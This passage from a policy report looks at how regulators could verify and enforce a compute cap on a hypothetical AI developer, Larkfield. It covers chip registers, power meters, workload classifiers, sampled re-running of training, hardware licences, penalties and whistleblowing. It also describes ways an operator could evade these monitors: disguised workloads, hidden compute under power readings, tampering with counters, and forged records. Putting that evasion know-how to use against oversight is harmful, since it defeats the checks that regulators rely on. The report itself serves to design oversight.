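Officials checking Larkfield's training run would want to know how many chips it has, how much computation they did, whether that computation was training, which model it produced, and whether Larkfield ran the required tests. No single method can establish all of this. Methods for counting chips and hours work today, but methods for measuring a run's FLOP directly are still being researched.

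*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Officials have to check that the computing a developer declares is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing on known or hidden chips. A method that does one job well may be useless for the other. Repeating part of a declared run, for example, reveals nothing about a second run in another building.

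### How many chips there are, and where

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identification number and record each sale, move and disposal. Larkfield's entry would list 20,000 numbers, which an inspector visiting the data centre could compare with the chips in the racks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. It rates inspections as deployable now and registers as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

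A register would start with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, 50 times as many as Larkfield has.

Officials would have to search for those chips, which gets harder as sites get smaller. A site with 20,000 chips draws about 20 megawatts, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, so the list of candidates is fairly short. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think officials can rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

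Chips could also help prove their location. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. This would show that Larkfield's chips were still in the country, but not what they were computing.

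### How much computation the chips did

If Larkfield rents its chips, the provider's invoices show how many chip-hours it used. Ansari also rates this method as deployable now. The invoices give only an upper limit on the computation. Larkfield's planned run takes 20.8 million chip-hours. If the chips always ran at full speed, they could perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is two and a half times Larkfield's cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

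Electricity offers a second measure, because every operation uses some energy. Officials could attach their own meter to the power supply, where Larkfield couldn't alter the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this would tell them. Their starting point is simple:

**total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead**

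An energy meter measures only the total energy used. The energy per operation depends on the data, the chip's voltage and the number format, all of which the operator controls, so the same reading could come from many different amounts of computation.

The study calculates the most hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. On Nvidia A100 chips, this limit was 1.16 in the worst case. It can be above 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. The 1.16 figure is deliberately cautious, and real hardware may not be able to reach it, but the study also gives a way of scheduling work that hid a share of at least 0.41. With the tightest extra restrictions in the study, which include letting officials repeat the declared work under the conditions they observed, the limit fell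 to 0.059.

For Larkfield's 43 days, these shares would come to roughly the following amounts, assuming that its chips behave like A100s:

| Evidence | Share of full capacity | Hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 1.16 | 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Power readings alone, amount that a known schedule could hide | 0.41 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Power readings with the tightest restrictions | 0.059 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

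A power meter alone could therefore miss a second run as large as the licensed one. With the restrictions, Larkfield could hide at most about 15% of its cap. That limit is useful, but it is still looser than the 10% tolerance that would be fair for a FLOP total. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which officials would need another method to confirm.

The most direct solution would be a counter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has FLOP counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults. The chip's firmware gives access to them, so an owner who wanted to deceive officials might be able to interfere with them. Ansari lists trustworthy on-chip metering among the methods that still need research and development.

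### Whether the chips were training a model

In each step of training, a model processes a batch of data, the software calculates how every parameter should change, and the chips update the parameters. Calculating the changes takes about twice as much computation as processing the data. A finished model answering questions only processes data, so its chips use power and memory in a different pattern.

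In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained software to classify them. The software was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest types of disguised work, which it hadn't seen before.

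These results depend on nobody tampering with the readings. That is a fairly safe assumption when a provider monitors a customer, because the provider controls the machine. But if Larkfield owns the chips, it could tamper with the readings unless the chips contain some protection that it can't remove.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from the use of finished models and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The software still detected at least 99% of the training disguised in three of these ways, and between 48% and 88% of the training disguised in the fourth. An additional rule raised detection of the fourth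 to at least 98%.

The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, Larkfield's 43-day run would take between 60 and 141 days, and even the smallest delay would add about $15 million to its chip costs.

Both studies used software that had learned to recognize training, so a new disguise might defeat it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this caught at least 99.9% of the hidden training. When he mixed 188 complete bursts of training into declared work, the method found them all, usually within about three seconds.

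It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each of Larkfield's 20,000 chips raised false alarms that often, officials would receive about 55,000 a day. They would have to look for alarms that many chips raised at the same time.

The method depends on the original recording. If the operator corrupts it, the monitor may miss hidden training. Kimpson found that testing the monitor on known training would expose some corrupted recordings but not all, so officials should supervise the recording closely.

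Putting one meter on the whole building would be cheaper. In a large run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this pattern to detect at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, they still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled or more than tripled the computation needed for the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power data were simulated, so somebody needs to repeat the work in a real data centre.

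Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise because the model spends much of its training time generating text, as a finished model does, rather than being updated. Neither of the studies that used a sensor on a single H200 included reinforcement learning.

Classification is also less useful against a developer that has permission to train, because licensed and unlicensed training look alike. It would help most when training should have stopped, for example after a stop rule has applied or the planned end of the run has passed.

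### Which model the run produced

Officials could confirm the whole history of a model by training it again, but that would cost as much as the original run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only a sample. He adapted a technique called proof-of-learning, which a developer can use to show that it owns a model. With later refinements, it would work roughly like this for Larkfield:

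1. Larkfield regularly saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and a list of the data it used since the last one.
2. It sends the authority a hash of each checkpoint and list. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.
3. Once the authority has the hashes, it picks some segments of the run at random.
4. Larkfield sends the checkpoints and data for those segments to a computer that both sides trust.
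5. The computer repeats each segment and compares its result with the checkpoint that Larkfield saved at the end.

The hashes stop Larkfield from rewriting its records after it learns which segments officials will check. The two results won't match perfectly, because large computations on these chips rarely give exactly the same result twice. *SciCheck* (2026), a recent version of the method, therefore compares the difference with how far the parameters moved during the segment.

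Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and officials check *k* of them, then:

**chance of checking at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k***

Suppose Larkfield divides its run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them. If officials repeat 59 segments chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. This takes about 0.6% of the run's computation, or $220,000 of chip time at Larkfield's prices. If only 1% of the segments were false, officials would need to repeat 299 to have the same chance, at a cost of about $1.1 million.

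Officials may pick a false segment and still not recognise it as false. Shavit notes that researchers had already found ways to deceive the original technique. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) keeps some of that technique's checks, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's performance during training, and adds new ones that need little enough computation to run on every segment. These checks make a convincing forgery harder, but nobody has proved it impossible.

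Storing the checkpoints also takes a lot of space. A checkpoint for a model with 400 billion parameters takes at least 800 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would take at least 8 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces this by drawing the sample in stages, with the developer keeping the chosen segments and deleting the rest after each one. If the authority sampled daily, Larkfield would need to hold about 185 terabytes at a time, plus the selected segments and the training software's working data.

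According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's design and data. The record would also let officials calculate Larkfield's total FLOP from the numbers of parameters and tokens.

The authority should then compare the last checkpoint with the model Larkfield uses. If Larkfield had left the final weeks of training out of the record, the two wouldn't match. Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes its hash, so Larkfield would have to record that step too.

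The record covers only what went into this model. To check for other models, officials could monitor the data that leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a device to every data cable running in or out of a data centre. The device would hash everything that passed through, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. If Larkfield had sent someone another model's parameters, the auditor could require it to produce the file or explain why it couldn't.

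This is still a design. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, a small fraction of the price of a training run.

### Whether the developer ran the required tests

Larkfield's draft licence requires tests each time the run grows by 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The checkpoints would let an outside laboratory do these tests. The laboratory would choose the checkpoint closest to the required point, confirm that its hash matched the one Larkfield had already sent, run the tests and sign the result. Larkfield then couldn't submit a weaker model for testing, although the real one might still underperform on the tests.

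Larkfield may not want an outside laboratory to hold its model's parameters. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, an area that keeps code and data hidden even from the computer's owner. In principle, the chip could run the test in this area and sign a statement of the score without revealing the model. Ansari reports that the versions on AI chips didn't yet support work spread across several chips. A very large model needs many chips even to answer questions, so for now the laboratory would probably have to test such a model at Larkfield's site.

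### What staff could report

Baker and colleagues' methods include three that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. They describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. An authority could set up a confidential channel for staff to report breaches of the licence, and limit it to that purpose.

It is hard to predict how well insider reports would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to the company. A report is unlikely to include an exact FLOP count, but an engineer could tell officials that the run had continued for a month after its planned end, or that a second set of logs existed. That information would be extremely useful to an inspector choosing among 10,000 segments.

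Officials could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. The people who ordered the chips, operated them and tested the model should all give roughly the same dates.

### Licences that chips could enforce

All of these methods reveal a breach after it has begun. A hardware-enabled mechanism could stop the run at the cap. Such a mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware that measures, reports or limits the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version called offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it holds a valid digital licence.

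A digital licence is a small file. The authority writes an allowance of computation and an expiry date into it, then signs it with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The chip also generates a new random number that each licence must include, so nobody can reuse an old one. A meter subtracts each operation from the allowance. When the allowance or the time runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

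If Larkfield's cap were divided equally, each of its 20,000 chips would get an allowance of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The authority could issue this in weekly portions of about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. In one design Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, Larkfield would need about eight years to add another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In practice, chips break and some do more work than others, so the authority would need a way to move unused allowance between them.

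The word "licence" has two meanings here, and a statute should keep them apart:

| | Legal licence | Digital licence |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids | A signed file that a chip checks before it works normally |
| What it can control | Anything officials can write as a condition | Only what a chip can measure, such as FLOP, time and perhaps location |
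| If the holder lied to get it | It may be void from the start | It works until it expires |
| If officials revoke it | Further training is unlawful at once | The chip may continue until the next renewal is due |
| If the holder breaks its terms | The holder may commit an offence | The chip slows down or stops |

A company's legal licence and its chips' digital licences can therefore lapse at different times. If officials revoked Larkfield's legal licence on a Monday and its chips had digital licences until Friday, the chips would still work for four days, but training on them would be unlawful. A fault in the renewal system could also stop a lawful run, and 20,000 idle chips cost $864,000 a day. The statute should state that a working digital licence is not legal permission, and the authority should pay for interruptions it causes by mistake.

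There are several designs but no working version for AI chips. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, and each circuit disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. According to Ansari, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) prefer a separate processor next to the AI chip, both in a tamper-proof case. Many such processors could combine their counts and certify that a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The owner would also have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working.

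Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but say that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for tamper-proof FLOP caps as part of a global pause, also concedes that not all of the hardware is ready. Physical security is probably the hardest requirement. Larkfield would have the chips in its own building for years, and a foreign government that wanted to remove the limit could spend a great deal trying.

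Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies had started when he wrote in April 2026, enough chips would be in use some time between late 2031 and 2034. Larkfield's present chips would have no meter or switch, so a licensing law that took effect before then would have to rely on the other methods.

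### How ready the methods are

| What officials want to know | Method | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Site inspection | Long experience in other industries | Deployable now |
| Number and location of chips | Chip register | Partial data on who owns chips | Near-term |
| Amount of computation | Provider's usage records | Billing systems | Deployable now |
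| Amount of computation | Power readings | Commercial meters, and experiments on A100 chips | Deployable now for rough checks |
| Amount of computation | Meter inside the chip | Counters meant for finding faults | Needs research and development |
| Whether it was training | Classification of workloads | Experiments, mostly on single chips | Deployable now with a cooperative operator, otherwise near-term |
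| Which model resulted | Re-running segments | Published methods and experiments | Needs research and development |
| Whether tests took place | Trusted execution environment | Security features on some AI chips | Needs research and development |

Ansari knew of no study that gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use when he made these ratings. Several have appeared since June 2026, so classification is now better understood than his rating suggests. But the experiments used single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data centres, and a rule that applied to 20,000 chips would need a trial closer to that size. Logging parameters on individual chips would support re-running, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that this logging would take one to five years to develop.

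Koopmanschap and Barten compare methods by how small a site can get before each one fails. They are fairly optimistic about known sites. If technical checks leave doubt about some chips, officials can have those chips switched off and keep checking that they stay off. Officials can also shut down the whole site as a last resort. Methods for finding hidden sites fail first as the relevant amount of computing falls.

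Seven of the eight proposals they reviewed include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work and only three include offline licensing. A new authority would do well to start with inspectors, because they can collect invoices, supervise sensors and secure checkpoints while the more advanced methods develop.

### If Larkfield used 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose Larkfield's cap is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and it actually uses 5 × 10^25. It could have kept its chips running for 72 days at the planned 40% utilisation. It could also have finished in the planned 43 days by raising utilisation to 67%, which is high but within the range that one developer has reported for its own training. Or it could have done the extra work on undeclared chips somewhere else. The records would differ in each case:

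| Record | 72 days on the same chips | 43 days at 67% utilisation | Extra chips elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's invoices | Reveal the excess | Look normal | Reveal it only if the other provider reports |
| Power readings alone | Show that the site stayed busy | Inconclusive | Show nothing unusual |
| Classification of workloads | Shows training after the planned end | Shows only the training that Larkfield declared | Shows nothing unless the other site has sensors |
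| Complete training record, checked by re-running samples | Reveals the excess | Reveals the excess | Reveals it if the work went into the same model |

In the 72-day case, the invoices would show about 34.7 million chip-hours instead of 20.8 million. Larkfield could have stayed under its cap only if utilisation had been below 24%. In the 43-day case, the invoices would match what officials expected. The power readings wouldn't be conclusive either, because the excess equals about 27% of the chips' full capacity and a known schedule could hide 41%.

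The training record is the strongest evidence in all three cases. If Larkfield's model has 400 billion parameters, the record should show about 20.8 trillion tokens instead of the 12.5 trillion that the cap allows. If Larkfield had shortened the record to hide the extra tokens, the last checkpoint in the record wouldn't match the model Larkfield was using.

A criminal court would need to be sure that Larkfield had exceeded the cap. Prosecutors' best case would combine the training record with a source that Larkfield didn't control, such as the provider's invoices or the results of re-running a sample. Hashes that Larkfield sent during the run would show that nobody had rewritten the record since. If the offence required knowledge, prosecutors would also need messages or testimony showing that someone senior enough knew the total.

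Larkfield's lawyers would challenge the measurement. Even if the true total were 30% lower than the prosecution's figure, it would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the cap plus a 10% tolerance. The prosecution could therefore still prove the condition offence despite a fairly large error. But a charge of unlicensed training might fail if the licence authorised a run of up to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and set the lower cap as a condition, because the same error would leave real doubt about whether Larkfield had exceeded its permission.

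An alarm from classification software would be weak evidence in court. Suppose a company says 10,000 chips are running a chatbot, but 100 of them are secretly being used for training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied, the software would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 300 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training.

A regulator needn't be sure to suspend the run. Under ControlAI's draft bill, for example, a reasonable belief would be enough for a suspension notice. Because suspensions are expensive, an alarm from one chip should lead only to a visit. But if the planned run ended on day 43, and on day 45 the meter and the invoices both indicated that all 20,000 chips were still training, officials would have good grounds to suspend training for a few days and demand the checkpoints.

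Larkfield might reply that it had lost the checkpoints. A court shouldn't treat that alone as proof that it had exceeded the cap. The licence should therefore make keeping the training record a separate condition. Officials could then suspend the licence, and prosecutors could bring a charge, without having to establish the missing total.

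## Would the penalties deter a large AI developer?

Even if prosecutors could prove a breach, Larkfield might decide beforehand that breaking its licence was worth the penalty. Most export-control fines are far too small to worry a company that expects to gain $1 billion from a breach. A power to stop a training run within days would probably deter such a company more than the prospect of a trial years later.

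### How large a fine would have to be

A company that cares only about money will obey the law if the penalty it expects is larger than the gain:

**chance of detection and punishment × penalty > gain from the breach**

Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and could earn an extra $1 billion by secretly exceeding its FLOP cap and releasing a better model before its competitors. A fine of 10% of turnover, or $4 billion, would deter Larkfield only if the chance of paying it were above 25%.

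A maximum fine of $3 million, about the level in some recent US state laws, can't deter this breach, because even if punishment were certain, Larkfield would keep $997 million after paying the fine.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed to cancel a $1 billion gain | Share of Larkfield's turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 billion | 50% |
| 10% | $10 billion | 25% |
| 25% | $4 billion | 10% |
| 50% | $2 billion | 5% |
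| 100% | $1 billion | 2.5% |

The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because prosecutors must also secure a conviction. If officials have a 60% chance of discovering the breach and prosecutors then have a 50% chance of a conviction, the chance of punishment is 30%. That is just enough to deter Larkfield if the court imposes the full $4 billion penalty. If the court imposes half, Larkfield's expected loss is $600 million and the breach is still profitable.

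Taking the model away adds a little deterrence. If Larkfield would lose the $1 billion gain as well as pay the $4 billion fine, the chance of being penalized needed to deter it falls from 25% to 20%. But a court can take the model away only after a trial, when the model may already have earned most of the $1 billion.

### What the formula leaves out

A conviction could cost Larkfield much more than the fine. Customers such as hospitals might leave, and officials might refuse its next licence application. If each new model brings in $3 billion, losing one licence would cost nearly as much as the maximum fine. Managers also fear prison, a penalty the company can't take on for them.

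Competitive pressure weakens deterrence. Suppose Larkfield believes a competitor is about to overtake it and that falling behind would cost it $5 billion. A $4 billion fine then wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain.

The formula also leaves out the harm to everyone else, because it compares the fine only with Larkfield's gain. If the model helped somebody start an epidemic, no fine could repair the damage, and Larkfield might not have enough money to compensate even the survivors. For risks of that kind, preventing the run matters much more than punishing the developer.

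### The maximum penalties

*The Export Control Order 2008* allows up to two years in prison for lying to obtain a licence or breaking a licence condition. The table compares these penalties with the US penalties in BIS's rules and those in ControlAI's draft bill.

| Offence | Prison | Fine | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK export licence offences | Up to 2 years | No stated limit in serious cases | A licence obtained by lying is void |
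| Wilful breach of US export rules | Up to 20 years | Up to $1 million | Loss of export privileges, forfeiture of seized property |
| UK bill: concealing information | Up to 2 years | No stated limit | None stated |
| UK bill: disobeying an inspector, suspension notice or emergency direction | Up to 2 years | No stated limit | None stated |
| UK bill: developing superintelligence, or pursuing automated AI research | Up to life | For a company, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Forfeiture and destruction of models |

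A fine of $1 million or $3 million would do little to deter Larkfield, so deterrence under American law has to come from other penalties. BIS can bar a company from exporting and from obtaining goods covered by the export rules. Such an order could cut off an AI developer's supply of advanced chips, which would hurt it far more than the fine.

The bill's turnover fine is large enough to matter to Larkfield, but it would be much weaker against a start-up. A company with billions in investment and no sales would face at most £18 million, which is less than Larkfield's run costs in chip time. The draft also counts only the offender's own turnover, not that of the rest of its corporate group, so Larkfield could limit the fine by training its model through a subsidiary with no sales. Prosecutors might be able to show that the parent company had committed the offence too, but basing the fine on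 the whole group's turnover would be simpler.

If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For Larkfield, that is about $5.5 million a day, more than six times what it spends on chips.

After a conviction for one of the main offences, the court would also have to order the developer to forfeit the models, data, code and hardware involved, including every copy. It would then have to order them destroyed unless investigators needed them. A start-up would fear this more than the fine. But the clause covers only items used in or produced by work on "an ASI system", meaning a superintelligence. A developer convicted of recklessly facilitating one could argue that no such system had existed. The clause also makes no exception for other people's property, so a court might have to destroy 20,000 chips that Larkfield had rented from an innocent provider.

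### How often the licence offences lead to punishment

The UK government's annual report on strategic export controls gives these figures for 2025:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Compliance checks on licence holders | 383 |
| Warning letters after those checks | 66 |
| Exporters with a suspended licence | 2 |
| Voluntary disclosures by exporters | 267 |
| Warning letters after voluntary disclosures | 212 |
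| Settlements | 4, totalling £4.29 million |
| Decisions to bring criminal charges | 2 |
| Convictions | 0 |

In routine checks, inspectors rated 18% of licence holders non-compliant, the worst of four grades. Typical reasons were exporting goods the licence didn't cover or shipping to a destination it didn't permit. When inspectors revisited 60 sites where they had earlier found problems, only five were non-compliant. A warning and a second visit seem to correct most ordinary mistakes, but this is weak evidence of how a company with $1 billion at stake would behave.

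The government lists only two convictions from 2021 to 2025, and both were for breaking the underlying prohibition. EDM Limited received an £80,000 penalty in 2024 for exporting military training equipment to Qatar. VWR International had to pay £660 plus costs in 2022 for exporting a controlled chemical to Pakistan.

Individuals can face harsher penalties, including prison. In early 2026, the Export Control Joint Unit announced that a court had jailed a company director. According to Global Sanctions' *UK publishes notice to exporters on recent HMRC criminal enforcement* (2026), Steven Gates had illegally exported thermal imaging rifle sights to Hong Kong and knowingly made an untrue declaration to HMRC. Prosecutors used customs law for his false statement, rather than the false-information offence.

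When companies break licence conditions, HMRC usually settles. Airbus Operations paid £6.4 million in July 2026, mainly for poor record-keeping. HMRC's *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026) describes this as the highest settlement HMRC had ever reached for strategic export offences. It would be less than 1% of Larkfield's $1 billion gain. At the low end, the Export Control Joint Unit records a payment of £10,900 in January 2025 for breaches of an export licence.

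HMRC normally settles out of court only when a breach was unintended and the company reported it, so prosecutors would have to take a company to court for a deliberate lie. The official list of convictions contains no such case, so the false-information offence has almost no recent record as a deterrent in British export control.

That may change, because HMRC is investigating more cases. It reported 51 criminal investigations in 2024–25, up from 5 in 2021–22, although it warns that it may count a long case in more than one year. For trade sanctions in 2025 and early 2026, Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* (2026) reports 22 criminal investigations, three charges and one settlement of about £1.16 million.

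### False end-user information in chip cases

American prosecutors have brought much larger cases over AI chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants by December 2026. One case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer.

The US Department of Justice announced the charges in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants are Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that they arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and used false documents to present that buyer as the end user. Many of the servers then allegedly went to China without a licence, including about $510 million worth within a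 few weeks in spring 2025.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage sites. Prosecutors say the staff were looking at non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Inspectors who count Larkfield's chips should therefore test some of them to make sure they work.

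Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges and has not yet stood trial, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant.

In a second case, prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, used false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports his arrest and first court appearance. He has been charged but not convicted.

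The alleged lies in these cases hid the need for a licence, and the charges are based on the ban on unlicensed exports. Such prosecutions can deter other smugglers, but they come too late to prevent the first use of the chips. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, about 28 months after the $510 million of shipments. Larkfield could complete its 43-day training run nearly 20 times in that period.

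### Prison for the people responsible

The people who decide to break a licence don't receive the whole gain. Larkfield might make $1 billion, but its head of training might get a $2 million bonus. A 10% chance of several years in prison could easily outweigh that bonus, whereas a 10% chance of a $4 billion fine wouldn't deter Larkfield.

Under ControlAI's draft, anyone partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty of it, so Larkfield's managers could face life imprisonment. The court would have to consider how senior each person was, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated.

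But the same draft sets a maximum sentence of two years for concealing information. A manager who feared a life sentence would have good reason to destroy the training record and risk the shorter term. The maximum for concealment should rise with the seriousness of the offence the person was trying to hide.

The company needs to face punishment as well, or its owners could keep the gain while an employee went to prison. Punishing the company would also give it a reason to supervise its senior staff. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the indictment pointed to "serious compliance failures" at Super Micro, which had apparently failed to detect the alleged scheme.

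### Self-reporting and whistle-blowing

In 2025, British exporters' own disclosures led to more than three times as many warning letters as official inspections did. HMRC is lenient with exporters who report themselves. That year it sent them 212 warning letters and 95 letters saying it would take no further action, and made only four settlement offers.

In June 2026, HMRC also began naming companies that settle, starting with Petrofac Facilities Management. Squire Patton Boggs asks how this will affect whether companies report breaches. Naming a company warns others and informs its customers, but it also gives companies more reason not to report their own breaches.

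BIS offers less certainty. It treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor and deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as an aggravating one, but it may still refer the case to prosecutors. A disclosure counts only if it arrives before the government has learned much the same facts from another source and started an inquiry, so a company has a reason to report quickly.

Suppose Larkfield discovers that it has exceeded its cap by accident. If there is a 10% chance that officials will find out and a court will impose the $4 billion fine, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $400 million. Reporting saves Larkfield money only if it costs less than that. If reporting meant deleting a model worth $1 billion, Larkfield would probably say nothing.

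The draft bill would protect people who reported accidents, but only if they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence, so a developer couldn't safely exceed its cap on purpose and then confess. It would also reduce the liability of people who helped to expose someone else's offence before coming under investigation themselves. The Home Secretary would have six months to write these rules, but the offences would take effect after three, so developers might have no protection for the first few months.

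Whistle-blowers can raise the chance of detection considerably. If 20 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 33%. With five employees, it is just under 10%. These figures are rough because colleagues influence one another, but they suggest that a breach is riskier when it needs more people's help.

The draft would require a secure, anonymous channel for reports and make retaliation a crime. It would also give immunity to people who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", and the main offences are in other parts of the bill. An engineer who had worked on an illegal run might therefore stay silent because reporting it could expose her to prosecution. The immunity should expressly cover the main offences.

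### Why a quick suspension may deter more than a trial

A suspension can stop Larkfield from making the gain. Suppose officials have a 60% chance of noticing the extra training and stopping it before the model is finished. Larkfield's expected gain then falls from $1 billion to $400 million, so a $4 billion fine deters it if the chance of punishment is above 10%, instead of 25%.

Delay is also expensive. If the $1 billion comes from releasing the model 100 days before a competitor, each day of suspension costs Larkfield $10 million, plus $864,000 for idle chips. Officials can order a suspension on less evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

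An ordinary administrative case would be too slow. Under *Part 766* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, a company has 30 days to answer a charging letter, and a hearing needs at least 30 days' notice unless the parties agree otherwise. Together, those periods are longer than Larkfield's run. BIS therefore has a separate power to issue temporary denial orders to prevent imminent violations, and an AI authority would need a similar power.

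A licensing law would also need to deal with a developer that ignored the order. The surest method is to cut off the developer's chips, but ControlAI's draft may not allow this when the chips are rented. The draft's notices and directions can go only to a suspected offender or to whoever developed or operates the AI system, and an innocent compute provider is neither. The law should let officials order the provider to stop supplying Larkfield, and protect the provider from being sued for obeying.

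These powers could do a lot of damage if officials made a mistake. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice and creates no right of appeal against one. Developers would need the same quick appeal against suspension notices as against changes to their licence conditions.

### The case against severe penalties

Very large penalties can discourage useful work. Suppose Larkfield intends to obey the law but sees a 2% chance of breaking it by accident and paying the full $4 billion. The expected cost is $80 million, more than twice the price of its chip time. Larkfield might cancel a run that officials would have licensed. It might also avoid testing its models for hacking ability, because a high score could become evidence against it.

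Severe penalties also give developers a reason to move abroad, outside the UK bill's reach. Parliament could extend the law to cover activity overseas, as it has for sanctions. Illumina Cambridge paid HMRC £7.4 million in 2026 for its part in supplying goods to Russia and elsewhere, even though the supply was between two overseas companies in its group. But the further Parliament extended the law, the more reason Larkfield would have to close its British business altogether.

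The largest fines and prison sentences should apply only to those who knowingly broke the law or concealed a breach. An honest developer could then test its model thoroughly and report an accident without risking a fine of a tenth of its turnover.

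## Could registration, audits or court orders do the work of a licence?

American lawmakers have mostly preferred weaker controls to licensing. Their laws and bills make developers register, publish safety plans or pay for audits, and two federal proposals would let an official or a judge halt a dangerous model. None requires approval before a training run starts, and neither does the EU's AI Act. Developers therefore don't have to wait for permission, but officials have to find evidence of danger while the run is under way.

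Larkfield's planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside most of these rules, because the state laws and the main federal bill apply only from 10^26 FLOP. So suppose Larkfield plans a successor run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 80,000 rented chips. The run again takes 43 days, and the chip time costs about $150 million.

### Filing a statement before training

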